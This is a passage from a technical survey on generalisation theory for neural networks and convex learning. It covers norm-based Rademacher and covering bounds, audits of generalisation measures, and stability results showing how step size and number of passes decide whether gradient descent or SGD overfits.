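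$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \le B_K\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_g \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\varphi(g(x_i))\Big\| \le 2B_K\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_g \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Big\|,$$

where $g$ ranges over networks with $K-1$ layers. The second inequality is the contraction lemma, which has an extra factor of 2 here because a length, like an absolute value, ignores the direction of the sum. The matrix $W_{K-1}$ now stands outside the activation and contributes a factor $B_{K-1}$. Repeating the step until only the inputs remain gives

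$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \le 2^{K-1}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^K B_j\Big)\frac{R}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the width $h$, but it grows exponentially with the depth. If the limits instead apply to the length of each unit's incoming weights separately, the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt h$ for every layer after the first. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that this factor reflects a real property of the class. In a network with at least three layers, a unit can be replaced with $h$ copies of itself, which the next layer averages. The averaging weights are all $1/h$, so their vector has length $1/\sqrt h$, and the product of the norms falls while the function stays the same. With enough hidden units, networks with arbitrarily small norms can fit any labelling of arbitrarily many points.

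Weight decay limits the sum of the squared weights over all layers, but the product of the layers' norms can still be large. With ten layers and a sum of 40, every layer can have norm 2, which makes the product 1,024. Neyshabur and colleagues show that under such a limit on the sum, the number of examples needed must grow exponentially with depth.

The factor $2^{K-1}$ is avoidable when the limits apply to each layer. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, start from an inequality that holds for any $\lambda > 0$:

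$$n\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \le \frac1\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{f} \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big).$$

They then peel off the layers inside the exponential. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but these factors now accumulate inside the logarithm, where $2^K$ adds only $K\ln 2/\lambda$. With $P = \prod_j B_j$, the remaining terms add at most $PR\sqrt n + \lambda P^2R^2n/2$. Minimising over $\lambda$ gives

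$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \le \big(\sqrt{2K\ln 2}+1\big)\frac{PR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof requires an activation function, such as ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The table compares the two bounds for 50,000 examples, with inputs of length at most 1 and all norm limits equal to 1.

| Number of layers | Bound of Neyshabur and colleagues | Bound of Golowich and colleagues |
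|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 2,345 | 0.028 |

Golowich and colleagues argue that, for some classes, depth should not matter at all. A ReLU network with one unit in every layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit, so if the product of its norms is at most $M$, its complexity is of order $MR/\sqrt n$ at any depth. They prove a depth-independent bound for general networks by replacing the factor $\sqrt{K/n}$ with

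$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(P/\Gamma)}{\sqrt n}},\ \sqrt{\frac Kn}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\Gamma$ is a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. A matrix's Frobenius norm equals its spectral norm only when the matrix has rank one, so that its output varies along a single direction. If $P/\Gamma$ is 1,000 and the network has 100 layers, at least one layer must have a ratio of these norms no greater than $1000^{1/100}$, or 1.07. That layer passes on little more than one number, and everything after it is almost a function of that number.

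The depth-independent bound shrinks more slowly with sample size, at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. With 50,000 examples and $P/\Gamma = 1{,}000$, it is smaller than the depth-dependent bound only beyond about 1,500 layers. Golowich and colleagues concede that the assumption is restrictive in practice, because $P$ grows at least as fast as $2^K$ if every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2.

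Ordinary layers can have large Frobenius norms. A layer of 512 units that passes its input on unchanged has 512 weights equal to 1, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6. For ten such layers the product of these norms is $3.5\times10^{13}$, although together the layers leave their input unchanged and each has a spectral norm of 1.

### Covering one layer at a time

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound in which only the spectral norms are multiplied across layers. They build a cover of the network's outputs on the sample, starting from the first layer. Let $s_j$ be the spectral norm of layer $j$, and let $b_j$ be the sum, over the layer's units, of the distance between each unit's incoming weights and reference weights fixed before training.

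To cover a single layer, they write its matrix as a weighted average of simple matrices, draw some of these at random and average the draws. About $(b_j\|X\|/\varepsilon)^2$ draws are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$, where $\|X\|^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the layer's inputs. Each draw has at most $2h^2$ possible results, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about $(b_j\|X\|/\varepsilon)^2\ln(2h^2)$. The width affects this bound only through $b_j$ and the logarithm.

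An error made in one layer grows by at most a factor of $s_j$ in each later layer. The covering numbers of the layers multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing the permitted error among the layers in the best way bounds the logarithm of the full covering number by

$$\frac{\|X\|^2\ln(2h^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\,C(w)^2, \qquad C(w) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^K s_j\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^K (b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

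where $\|X\|$ now refers to the original inputs. Because this expression grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, the proof needs the truncated form of Dudley's integral and pays a logarithmic factor. After a union over norms and margins, the theorem holds for every network and every $\gamma > 0$ at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the population error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, plus a term of order

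$$\frac{\|X\|\,C(w)\ln h}{\gamma n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

again up to logarithmic factors.

If the reference weights are zero, every ratio $b_j/s_j$ is at least 1, so the sum in $C(w)$ contributes a factor of at least $K^{3/2}$. Golowich and colleagues conclude that the bound becomes trivial once the depth is of order $n^{1/3}$, even when the product of the spectral norms stays constant. For 50,000 examples, $n^{1/3}$ is about 37. The ten layers that pass on their input unchanged have $b_j = 512$ each, so $C(w)$ is about 16,200. With inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, $C(w)/\sqrt n$ is about 72. Choosing the identity matrix as the reference makes every $b_j$ zero here. Bartlett and colleagues recommend this choice for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.

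Norm-based bounds cannot drop the product of norms, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of a class that limits only the product of the spectral norms is at least proportional to that limit. Golowich and colleagues show that limiting spectral norms alone leaves a factor of $\sqrt h$ in the complexity, so a bound without that factor must also include some other norm, like $b_j$.

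Bartlett and colleagues also measured these quantities on AlexNet, trained by plain SGD with a step size of 0.01 and no regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error, for both true and random labels. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins looked alike for true and random labels. After division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, a distinction that a class-level bound cannot make.

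The experiment compares curves and does not produce a numerical guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the norms to make them visible on the same plot as the error. They also state that the theory lacks an analysis showing that SGD returns networks with large margins.

### Bounds published in 2026

One way to tighten a norm bound is to restrict what the network does on each input. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units, of which at most $k$ are active on any input. Let $B$ limit the length of each unit's weights, after multiplication by the size of its output weight, and let $\beta$ limit the thresholds in the same way. For some constant $C$, the complexity is at most

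$$C\,BR\,\min\Big\{k,\ \sqrt{\frac{hk}{n}}\,\ln^{3/2}(2n)\Big\} + \frac{k\beta}{\sqrt n}.$$

An earlier bound by Awasthi and colleagues had an extra factor of the square root of the input dimension. The factor $\sqrt{hk/n}$ comes from counting active pairs of units and examples, which number at most $kn$ even if the active units change from one input to the next. Li and colleagues remove the dimension factor by covering the outputs of a single unit in a way that keeps every zero output exactly zero, then applying one chaining argument to all activation counts together. This avoids counting the possible patterns of active units. A matching lower bound shows that the rate is correct up to the logarithm.

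Bounding each unit separately gives $2h(BR+\beta)/\sqrt n$ without assuming sparsity. The sparse bound has a better rate, by a factor of $\sqrt{h/k}$. But with the constants from the proof and 50,000 examples, it is smaller only when $h$ is more than about 18 million times $k$.

The set of inputs on which the network must be sparse also matters. If it is the whole ball of radius $R$ and the thresholds are zero, then for almost every input $x$, each unit is active on either $x$ or $-x$. The network can therefore have at most $2k$ useful units, and the dependence on width disappears. Thresholds comparable to $BR$ bring that dependence back. The theorem requires the set to be fixed before sampling, so it doesn't cover a network that training has made sparse only on the training examples.

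Another approach measures how far training has moved the weights instead of how large they are. Trained networks often stay close to their random starting point, which does not depend on the sample, so the bound can cover a ball of weights centred there. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gave a bound of this kind that does not depend on the network's size, but the bound requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

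Lei and Xie remove that requirement for networks with one hidden layer. Let unit $j$ start with incoming weights $w_j^{0}$, end with $w_j$ and have output weight $v_j$. Their measure is the path norm of the distance from initialisation,

$$\kappa = \sum_{j=1}^h |v_j|\,\|w_j - w_j^{0}\|.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, and for a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the output, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\|v\|}{n}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\varphi(w_j^{0}\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2} + \frac{\kappa}{n}\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

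The first term accounts for the random features at the start and, under a standard initialisation, does not grow with width. The second accounts for training. To prove the bound, Lei and Xie group the units by how far they moved, into shells of doubling radius, and bound the complexity of each shell. A lower bound on the complexity matches their upper bound up to a logarithm.

Earlier bounds used the product of the Frobenius norms of $v$ and of the change in the hidden weights, which can be much larger than $\kappa$. If every $v_j$ is $1/\sqrt h$ and only one hidden unit's weights change, the product is $\sqrt h$ times $\kappa$. For the widest network Lei and Xie trained, $\sqrt h$ is 512.

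They tested the bound on two binary tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The networks had up to 262,144 hidden units and, for MNIST, more than $2\times10^8$ weights. With all constants included, theirs was the only one of the bounds compared that stayed below 1 in every setting. The tasks were easy, however, and the MNIST runs used a step size of 0.001 and ended after 20 epochs or once the training error fell below 0.1. Short runs with small steps tend to keep the weights near their starting point. Those choices affect the bound through $\kappa$, and a longer run that moved the weights farther would give a larger value.

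Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace norms with the number of directions that the trained features occupy. The features of a layer are its outputs on the sample, and their effective dimension $r_j$ is a smoothed version of the rank, which ignores directions with almost no variation. Let $h_j$ be the width of layer $j$, with $h_0$ the number of inputs and $r_0$ the effective dimension of the inputs themselves. Stated informally, without constants and logarithms, the bound on the gap is

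$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^K (h_j+h_{j-1})\,r_{j-1}}.$$

Two layers of 512 units are connected by 262,144 weights. If the features entering that step span ten dimensions, the step adds 10,240 to the sum and, with 50,000 examples, contributes about 0.45 to the bound. If they span all 512 dimensions, it contributes 3.2.

The theory behind this bound gives each model its own complexity. The prior is a total weight of 1 spread over the class before any data is seen. The pointwise dimension of a model at resolution $\varepsilon$ is $\ln(1/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of the prior within distance $\varepsilon$ of the model. Placing the prior evenly on the centres of an $\varepsilon$-cover makes the pointwise dimension at most $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ for every model, which recovers the covering-number bound. A better prior gives some models a much smaller value.

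In the experiments, wider networks had lower complexity by this measure, training compressed the features, and SGD with momentum tended to reach low-complexity weights. But the unconditional theorem uses a distance measured partly on the population, which nobody can observe. A version that uses only the training sample needs an extra condition relating features on the sample to features on the population, and Li and Xu leave open when that condition holds.

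### Testing the measures on trained networks

A bound on the final weights reflects training correctly only if it changes with training settings as the generalisation gap does. *Fantastic generalization measures and where to find them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020) and *In search of robust measures of generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared many measures by changing a training setting and checking whether each measure and the network's performance moved together. Zhang and Louis review this work in *Position* (2025) and note that these comparisons often checked only the direction of the change, and that no single measure explained generalisation under every intervention.

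Zhang and Louis then audited the measures by changing one setting at a time and recording each measure's size and trend. Their main example is a path norm for deep networks, which is computed by squaring every weight, feeding in an input of all ones, adding up the outputs, dividing by $n$ and taking the square root. It is a strong candidate because it doesn't change when scale moves from one layer to the next. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, using SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

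| Optimiser and step size | Path norm on small samples | Trend as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about $10^5$ | steady fall |
| Adam, 0.01 | about $10^{-1}$ | falls and rises |
| Adam, 0.001 | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | fall by four orders of magnitude |

The test error barely changed between the three settings. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not help, since the two curves moved together.

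The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all the training labels. With a step size of 0.01, SGD reached that point at about epoch 27, and the path norm then declined slowly from about 500. Adam reached it at about epoch 114, and the path norm went on rising. Zhang and Louis suggest that larger outputs still reduce the cross-entropy loss once every label is right, and that Adam amplifies this growth in outputs more than SGD does. The margin measure was more stable and followed a similar course under both optimisers.

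The most damaging result comes from Zhang and Louis, who trained on 10,000 images with a growing share of wrong labels. Under SGD with a step size of 0.001, the path norm lay between $10^4$ and $10^5$ and fell as the labels got worse. With a step size of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose as the labels got worse. The first trend suggests that harder data produce simpler networks, and the second suggests the opposite. Bartlett and colleagues had found that their measure separated true from random labels, but they kept the step size at 0.01 throughout.

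Linear regression offers a possible explanation. Different optimisers can favour different perfect fits, such as the one with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm for some $p$. The $\ell_p$ norm is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of the weights' absolute values. Zhang and Louis report that the $\ell_r$ norm of such a fit changes steadily with $n$ if $r < 2(p-1)$ and levels off if $r > 2(p-1)$. The $\ell_{1.5}$ norm therefore keeps changing when the optimiser favours a small $\ell_2$ norm but levels off when it favours a small $\ell_{1.5}$ norm. A measure's trend can thus reverse because the optimiser's implicit bias has changed.

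For each measure, Zhang and Louis computed the typical ratio between its values for pairs of runs whose test errors differed by no more than 1, 2 or 5 percentage points, then subtracted the variation due to the random seed alone. The runs covered two datasets, three architectures, seven step sizes, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. Path norms, spectral distances from initialisation and standard PAC-Bayes measures, which compare the trained weights with a prior, were all highly unstable.

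They also constructed a case in which the predictions are exactly equal. Normalisation layers make many networks scale-invariant, so multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change the output. For these networks, Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a fixed step size and fixed weight decay computes the same function at every step as a run with a growing step size and a suitable weight-decay schedule, even though the second run's weights grow exponentially relative to the first's. With momentum 0.9, a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem allows a growth factor of $1/0.9$ per step, which makes the weights about 38,000 times larger after 100 steps. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights grows with them.

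Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure ought to respond to the optimiser. The optimiser, its schedule and its batch size influence which model training selects, so a measure that ignored them could hide real differences between training recipes. They agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes, but they criticise many measures for changing substantially while predictions and test error stay essentially the same. Another objection is that newer measures already correct for scale. They reply that normalised measures and measures relative to the starting point also reversed their trends in the audit.

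The reply is fully convincing only for the scale-invariant runs, where the two networks compute the same function. In other runs, two networks with equal test error can still make different mistakes, so a measure may reasonably assign them different values. The audit does not refute the theorems, because an upper bound can be loose for one run and tight for another, but it does count against using these measures to explain why one training recipe generalises better than another. Stability alone is not a reason to prefer a measure. The number of weights was perfectly stable in the audit because it is the same for every run of a given architecture.

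## Convex problems in which step size and number of steps decide generalisation

The measures that Zhang and Louis audited often changed with the optimiser while the test error stayed the same. For neural networks, nobody can yet calculate how much the optimiser contributes to population risk. Convex problems are simpler, and in some of them gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent provably reach very different population risks from the same sample and model class. Theorists can also bound the gap in terms of the step size and the number of steps.

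### What one pass of SGD achieves

In stochastic convex optimisation, the weight vector $w$ lies in the unit ball of $d$-dimensional space, and the loss $\ell(w,z)$ of every example is convex and Lipschitz in $w$. Convex means that the graph of the loss never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. An example $z$ can be anything that determines a loss function, not only an input with a label. The learner receives $n$ independent examples and tries to make the excess risk small. Most formulas below set the Lipschitz constant to 1.

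If a step leaves the ball, the optimiser moves to the nearest point in the ball. Where the loss has a kink and therefore no gradient, the optimiser uses a subgradient, the slope of any plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it. The output is usually the average of the weights visited.

For linear models with a convex Lipschitz loss, the bound $BR/\sqrt n$ gives uniform convergence in any dimension. For general convex losses, the covering argument bounds the worst-case gap only to order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms, and this bound is useless once $d$ exceeds $n$.

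One pass of SGD does much better. Let $w^*$ be the best weights in the ball and $g_t$ the subgradient on the example used at step $t$. Expanding the square, and using the fact that moving back into the ball never increases the distance to $w^*$, gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + \eta^2.$$

During the first pass, $w_t$ depends only on earlier examples, so the current example is fresh. The average of $g_t$ is then a subgradient of the population risk itself, and convexity makes the average of $g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$ at least $R(w_t)-R(w^*)$. Adding up the $n$ steps and rearranging gives, for the averaged weights $\bar w$ and a start at the origin,

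$$\mathbb{E}[R(\bar w)] - R(w^*) \le \frac{1}{2\eta n} + \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

With $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$ the right-hand side is $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. This bound does not depend on the dimension, and no algorithm can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor. The proof does not compare population risk with empirical risk. It fails in the second pass because $w_t$ then already depends on the example being used.

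### Problems in which some ERMs overfit

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that a convex problem can be learnable even though ERMs can fail on it. In the simplest version of the construction, each example is a list of $d$ fair coin flips, $z(k) = 0$ or 1, and the loss is $\sum_k z(k)\,w(k)^2$. The origin has zero loss on every example. Any given coordinate is 0 in all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so if $d$ is much larger than $2^n$, some coordinate is almost certainly 0 in all of them. The weight vector with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere has zero training loss, so it is an ERM, but its population risk is 1/2.

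This takes an enormous dimension, more than a million for just 20 examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced it to $6n$. His construction starts from a set $U$ of at least $2^{d/6}$ vectors of length 1, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Such sets exist because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Each training example is a random subset $V$ of $U$, which contains each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss is

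$$\ell(w,V) = \max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V} v\cdot w\Big\}.$$

This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz because it is a maximum of convex, 1-Lipschitz functions. At a vector $u$ from $U$, the loss is 1 if $V$ contains $u$. Otherwise, every $v$ in $V$ has $v \cdot u \le 1/2$, so the loss is 1/2. The population risk is therefore 3/4 at $u$ and 1/2 at the origin.

Suppose that none of the $n$ training subsets contains $u$. Then $u$ has a training loss of 1/2, the lowest possible value, so it is an ERM with an excess risk of 1/4. The training subsets miss any given vector with probability $2^{-n}$, so for $n \le d/6$ the probability that they miss none is at most

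$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{d/6}} \le e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

With 10,000 examples and 60,000 weights, there is therefore at least a 63 per cent probability that an empirical risk minimiser that generalises badly exists. Neither smoothing the kinks in the loss nor penalising the sum of the absolute weights removes the problem, although the excess risk in Feldman's smooth version is only 1/128.

Feldman proved that, for accuracy $\varepsilon$, uniform convergence needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples and some ERMs need on the order of $d/\varepsilon$. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) reports that a later upper bound for ERMs matches his lower bound up to logarithms. The worst ERM therefore has an excess risk of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$. The three rates compare as follows for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

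| Dimension $d$ | Worst-case gap, $\sqrt{d/n}$ | Excess risk of the worst ERM | Excess risk of one-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

These constructions don't show that an ordinary optimiser would find a bad ERM. Feldman's loss is constant near the origin, so GD and SGD started there never move and return a perfect solution. To draw conclusions about a particular optimiser, we need to use a property of that optimiser.

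### Algorithmic stability

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identified that property as stability, which belongs to a learning rule rather than a hypothesis class. They proved that a problem is learnable for all distributions exactly when some stable rule approaches the minimum empirical risk as $n$ grows. Stability can hold even where uniform convergence fails. Researchers had applied the idea since the 1970s to nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose hypothesis class has unbounded complexity.

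Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied it to SGD. An algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and for every test example $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S),z) - \ell(A(S'),z)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average is over the algorithm's own randomness. The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most $\varepsilon$.

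The proof uses a ghost sample $z'_1,\dots,z'_n$, as the Rademacher bound does. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training sample with $z_i$ replaced by $z'_i$. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ come from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_S(A(S))\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z_i)\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z'_i)\big].$$

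The model $A(S)$ did not train on $z'_i$, so its average loss on that example is its population risk. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S)) - \hat R_S(A(S))\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z'_i) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}),z'_i)\big].$$

The samples $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ differ in one example, so each term is at most $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the trained model throughout and never replaces it with a supremum over the class, but stability must be proved separately for each algorithm.

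### Smooth losses and the sum of the step sizes

Hardt and colleagues analyse SGD on convex losses that are $L$-Lipschitz and $\beta$-smooth. Smoothness here means that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\beta$ times that distance. They run SGD on two samples that differ in one example, with the same starting point and the same random choices, and track the distance $\delta_t$ between the two weight vectors.

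At most steps, both runs use the same example. Let $g$ and $g'$ be its gradients at the two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$. After the step, the squared distance is

$$\delta_t^2 - 2\eta\,(g-g')\cdot(w-w') + \eta^2\|g-g'\|^2.$$

For a convex $\beta$-smooth loss, $(g-g')\cdot(w-w')$ is at least $\|g-g'\|^2/\beta$. If $\eta \le 2/\beta$, the middle term therefore outweighs the last one, and the two runs don't move apart. With probability $1/n$, a step uses the one example that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\eta L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta L$. On average,

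$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le \mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2L\eta_t}{n}.$$

Adding up the steps and multiplying by $L$, to turn a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives the theorem:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t.$$

With $L = 1$, 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. After 100 epochs it is 2, which is as much as a 1-Lipschitz loss can vary over the unit ball, so the bound is vacuous. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the bound unchanged, and it does not depend on the number of weights.

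The paper also shows how common training techniques affect the bound. Averaging the weights over the run halves it. Clipping the gradients to a maximum length limits $L$. If the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction, the steps pull the runs closer together, and the bound becomes $2L^2/(\gamma n)$ for any number of steps. Adding weight decay to a convex loss makes it strongly convex.

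Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by $1+\eta\beta$. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound by using the steps before SGD first meets the differing example, but they have to assume step sizes of at most $c/t$ at step $t$. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with $p = \beta c/(1+\beta c)$, the bound is

$$\frac{(2cL^2)^{1-p}\;T^{\,p}}{p\,(n-1)}.$$

With $L = c = 1$, 10,000 examples and a million steps, the non-convex bound is 0.28 for $\beta = 1$ but 33 for $\beta = 10$. Hardt and Recht describe it as much weaker than the convex bound.

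### Losses with kinks

The argument that steps on a shared example do not move two runs further apart requires a smooth loss. With the loss $|w|$ for a single weight and a step size of 0.1, one step on the same example moves two runs from 0.001 and −0.001 to −0.099 and 0.099, which makes the distance between them 99 times larger.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, bounded this effect. For full-batch GD on two samples that differ in one example, the gradients at the same point differ by at most $2L/n$. Convexity still guarantees that the middle term in the expanded square can't push the runs apart when both use the same function, but it no longer offsets the last term. The squared distance therefore satisfies

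$$\delta_{t+1}^2 \le \delta_t^2 + 4L^2\eta^2 + \frac{4L\eta}{n}\,\delta_t.$$

The constant term adds up to $4L^2\eta^2T$ over the run, whose square root is $2L\eta\sqrt T$. The remaining term contributes at most $4L\eta T/n$. Up to constants, and with $L=1$, the expected gap is therefore at most

$$\eta\sqrt T + \frac{\eta T}{n}.$$

The same bound holds for SGD with repeated passes. The paper also proves matching lower bounds on the distance between the runs, so a better proof can't remove the term $\eta\sqrt T$ from the stability bound for these algorithms.

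A small gap is useful only if training also reduces the empirical risk. Averaging the GD weights over training gives a training loss within about $\eta + 1/(\eta T)$ of the minimum. The table gives the main terms for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants.

| Steps $T$ | Step size $\eta$ | Training term $1/(\eta T)$ | $\eta\sqrt T$ | $\eta T/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
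| $10^8$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $10^{10}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first row shows the standard setting, $T=n$ and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, for which the bound is vacuous. In the second row, training uses much smaller steps for much longer and reaches an excess risk of about 0.01, the same as one-pass SGD. In the third, training continues at the second row's step size for 100 times as long, and the bound is vacuous again.

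Reaching the rate $1/\sqrt n$ through this bound takes at least on the order of $n^2$ steps. The training term requires $\eta T$ to be at least about $\sqrt n$, while the first stability term requires $\eta\sqrt T$ to be at most about $1/\sqrt n$. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that $\sqrt T$ must be at least about $n$. With 10,000 examples, this means about $10^8$ steps, or $10^{12}$ per-example gradient computations for full-batch GD, compared with 10,000 for one pass of SGD.

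### Gradient descent overfits where one-pass SGD does not

An unstable algorithm need not overfit. One-pass SGD with $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$ is as unstable as the bound allows, yet its excess risk is optimal. GD might therefore also have done much better than its stability bound. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) proved that GD can do as badly as the term $\eta\sqrt T$ allows.

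Their loss combines three parts, and each example is again a list of coin flips $z(k)$:

1. A penalty for moving along any coordinate with $z(k)=1$. Coordinates that are 0 in every training example are free to move during training but costly on new examples.
2. The term $\max\{0, \max_k w(k)\}$, which has a kink at the origin. When some coordinates are positive, its subgradient pushes one of them down by a full step $\eta$.
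3. A very small linear term, which pushes coordinate $k$ slightly up if $z(k)=0$ and more strongly down if $z(k)=1$.

In its first step, GD averages the third part over the whole sample. The average is tuned so that this step makes a coordinate slightly positive exactly when that coordinate is 0 in every training example. The second part then pushes these coordinates down one at a time, each by $\eta$. After $T$ steps, the weights have moved a distance of about $\eta\sqrt T$ in directions that do not increase the training loss, and the population risk is higher by an amount of the same order.

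For any fixed $\eta$ and $T$, the excess risk of GD on the worst problem is therefore at least of order $\eta\sqrt T + 1/(\eta T)$, capped at a constant. The best step size, of order $T^{-3/4}$, balances the two terms and gives a lower bound of order $T^{-1/4}$. To reach an excess risk of 0.01, GD needs on the order of $10^8$ steps, whereas SGD needs on the order of $10^4$. Adding a squared-norm penalty to the training loss, with the usual decreasing step sizes, does not reduce the number of steps GD needs.

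One-pass SGD avoids this problem because its weights at step $t$ depend on only the first $t-1$ examples, so it cannot yet identify which coordinates will still be 0 at the end of the sample. GD uses the whole sample in its first step.

Amir and colleagues' construction needs a dimension of at least $T\cdot2^{n+5}$, which left open whether GD could fail in a realistic dimension. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, reduced the dimension to order $n^2$ for $T=n$. They place many copies of Feldman's set of vectors in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and GD takes a single step in each copy. Their loss is differentiable, so the failure no longer depends on an unfavourable choice of subgradient at a kink.

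The same technique shows that one-pass SGD with $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ can end with a training loss that is a constant amount above the minimum, although its population risk is nearly optimal. A small generalisation gap can't explain why one-pass SGD works in these problems, since its training loss can be a poor estimate of its population risk.

Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the required dimension to order $n + T^{1/3}$ and covered dimensions smaller than $n$. With the common choice $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$ and up to about $n^{1.5}$ steps, the excess risk of GD can be of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$. This is the rate for the worst minimiser of the training loss, so GD has no advantage over that minimiser on such problems.

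These lower bounds describe rates, and their constants can be tiny. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 4, Livni's lower bound on excess risk is at most about 0.000007, even when $d$ is large and $\eta\sqrt T$ exceeds 1. The corresponding bound from Amir and colleagues is about 0.02. The proofs were not optimised for large constants, but "GD overfits" here does not mean that anyone has demonstrated a large loss of accuracy.

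### The second pass

What happens to SGD after its first pass was unclear until Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that from the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt T,$$

the same as for GD. This holds whether or not SGD reshuffles the examples between passes, and a dimension of about $512n$ is enough.

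With 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the excess risk of SGD is of order 0.01 after one pass and can reach a constant after two. A smaller step size helps only partly. The best choice for two passes is about 0.0006, which gives an excess risk of order 0.08. SGD matches the single-pass rate again only after about 10,000 passes, with a step size of $10^{-6}$.

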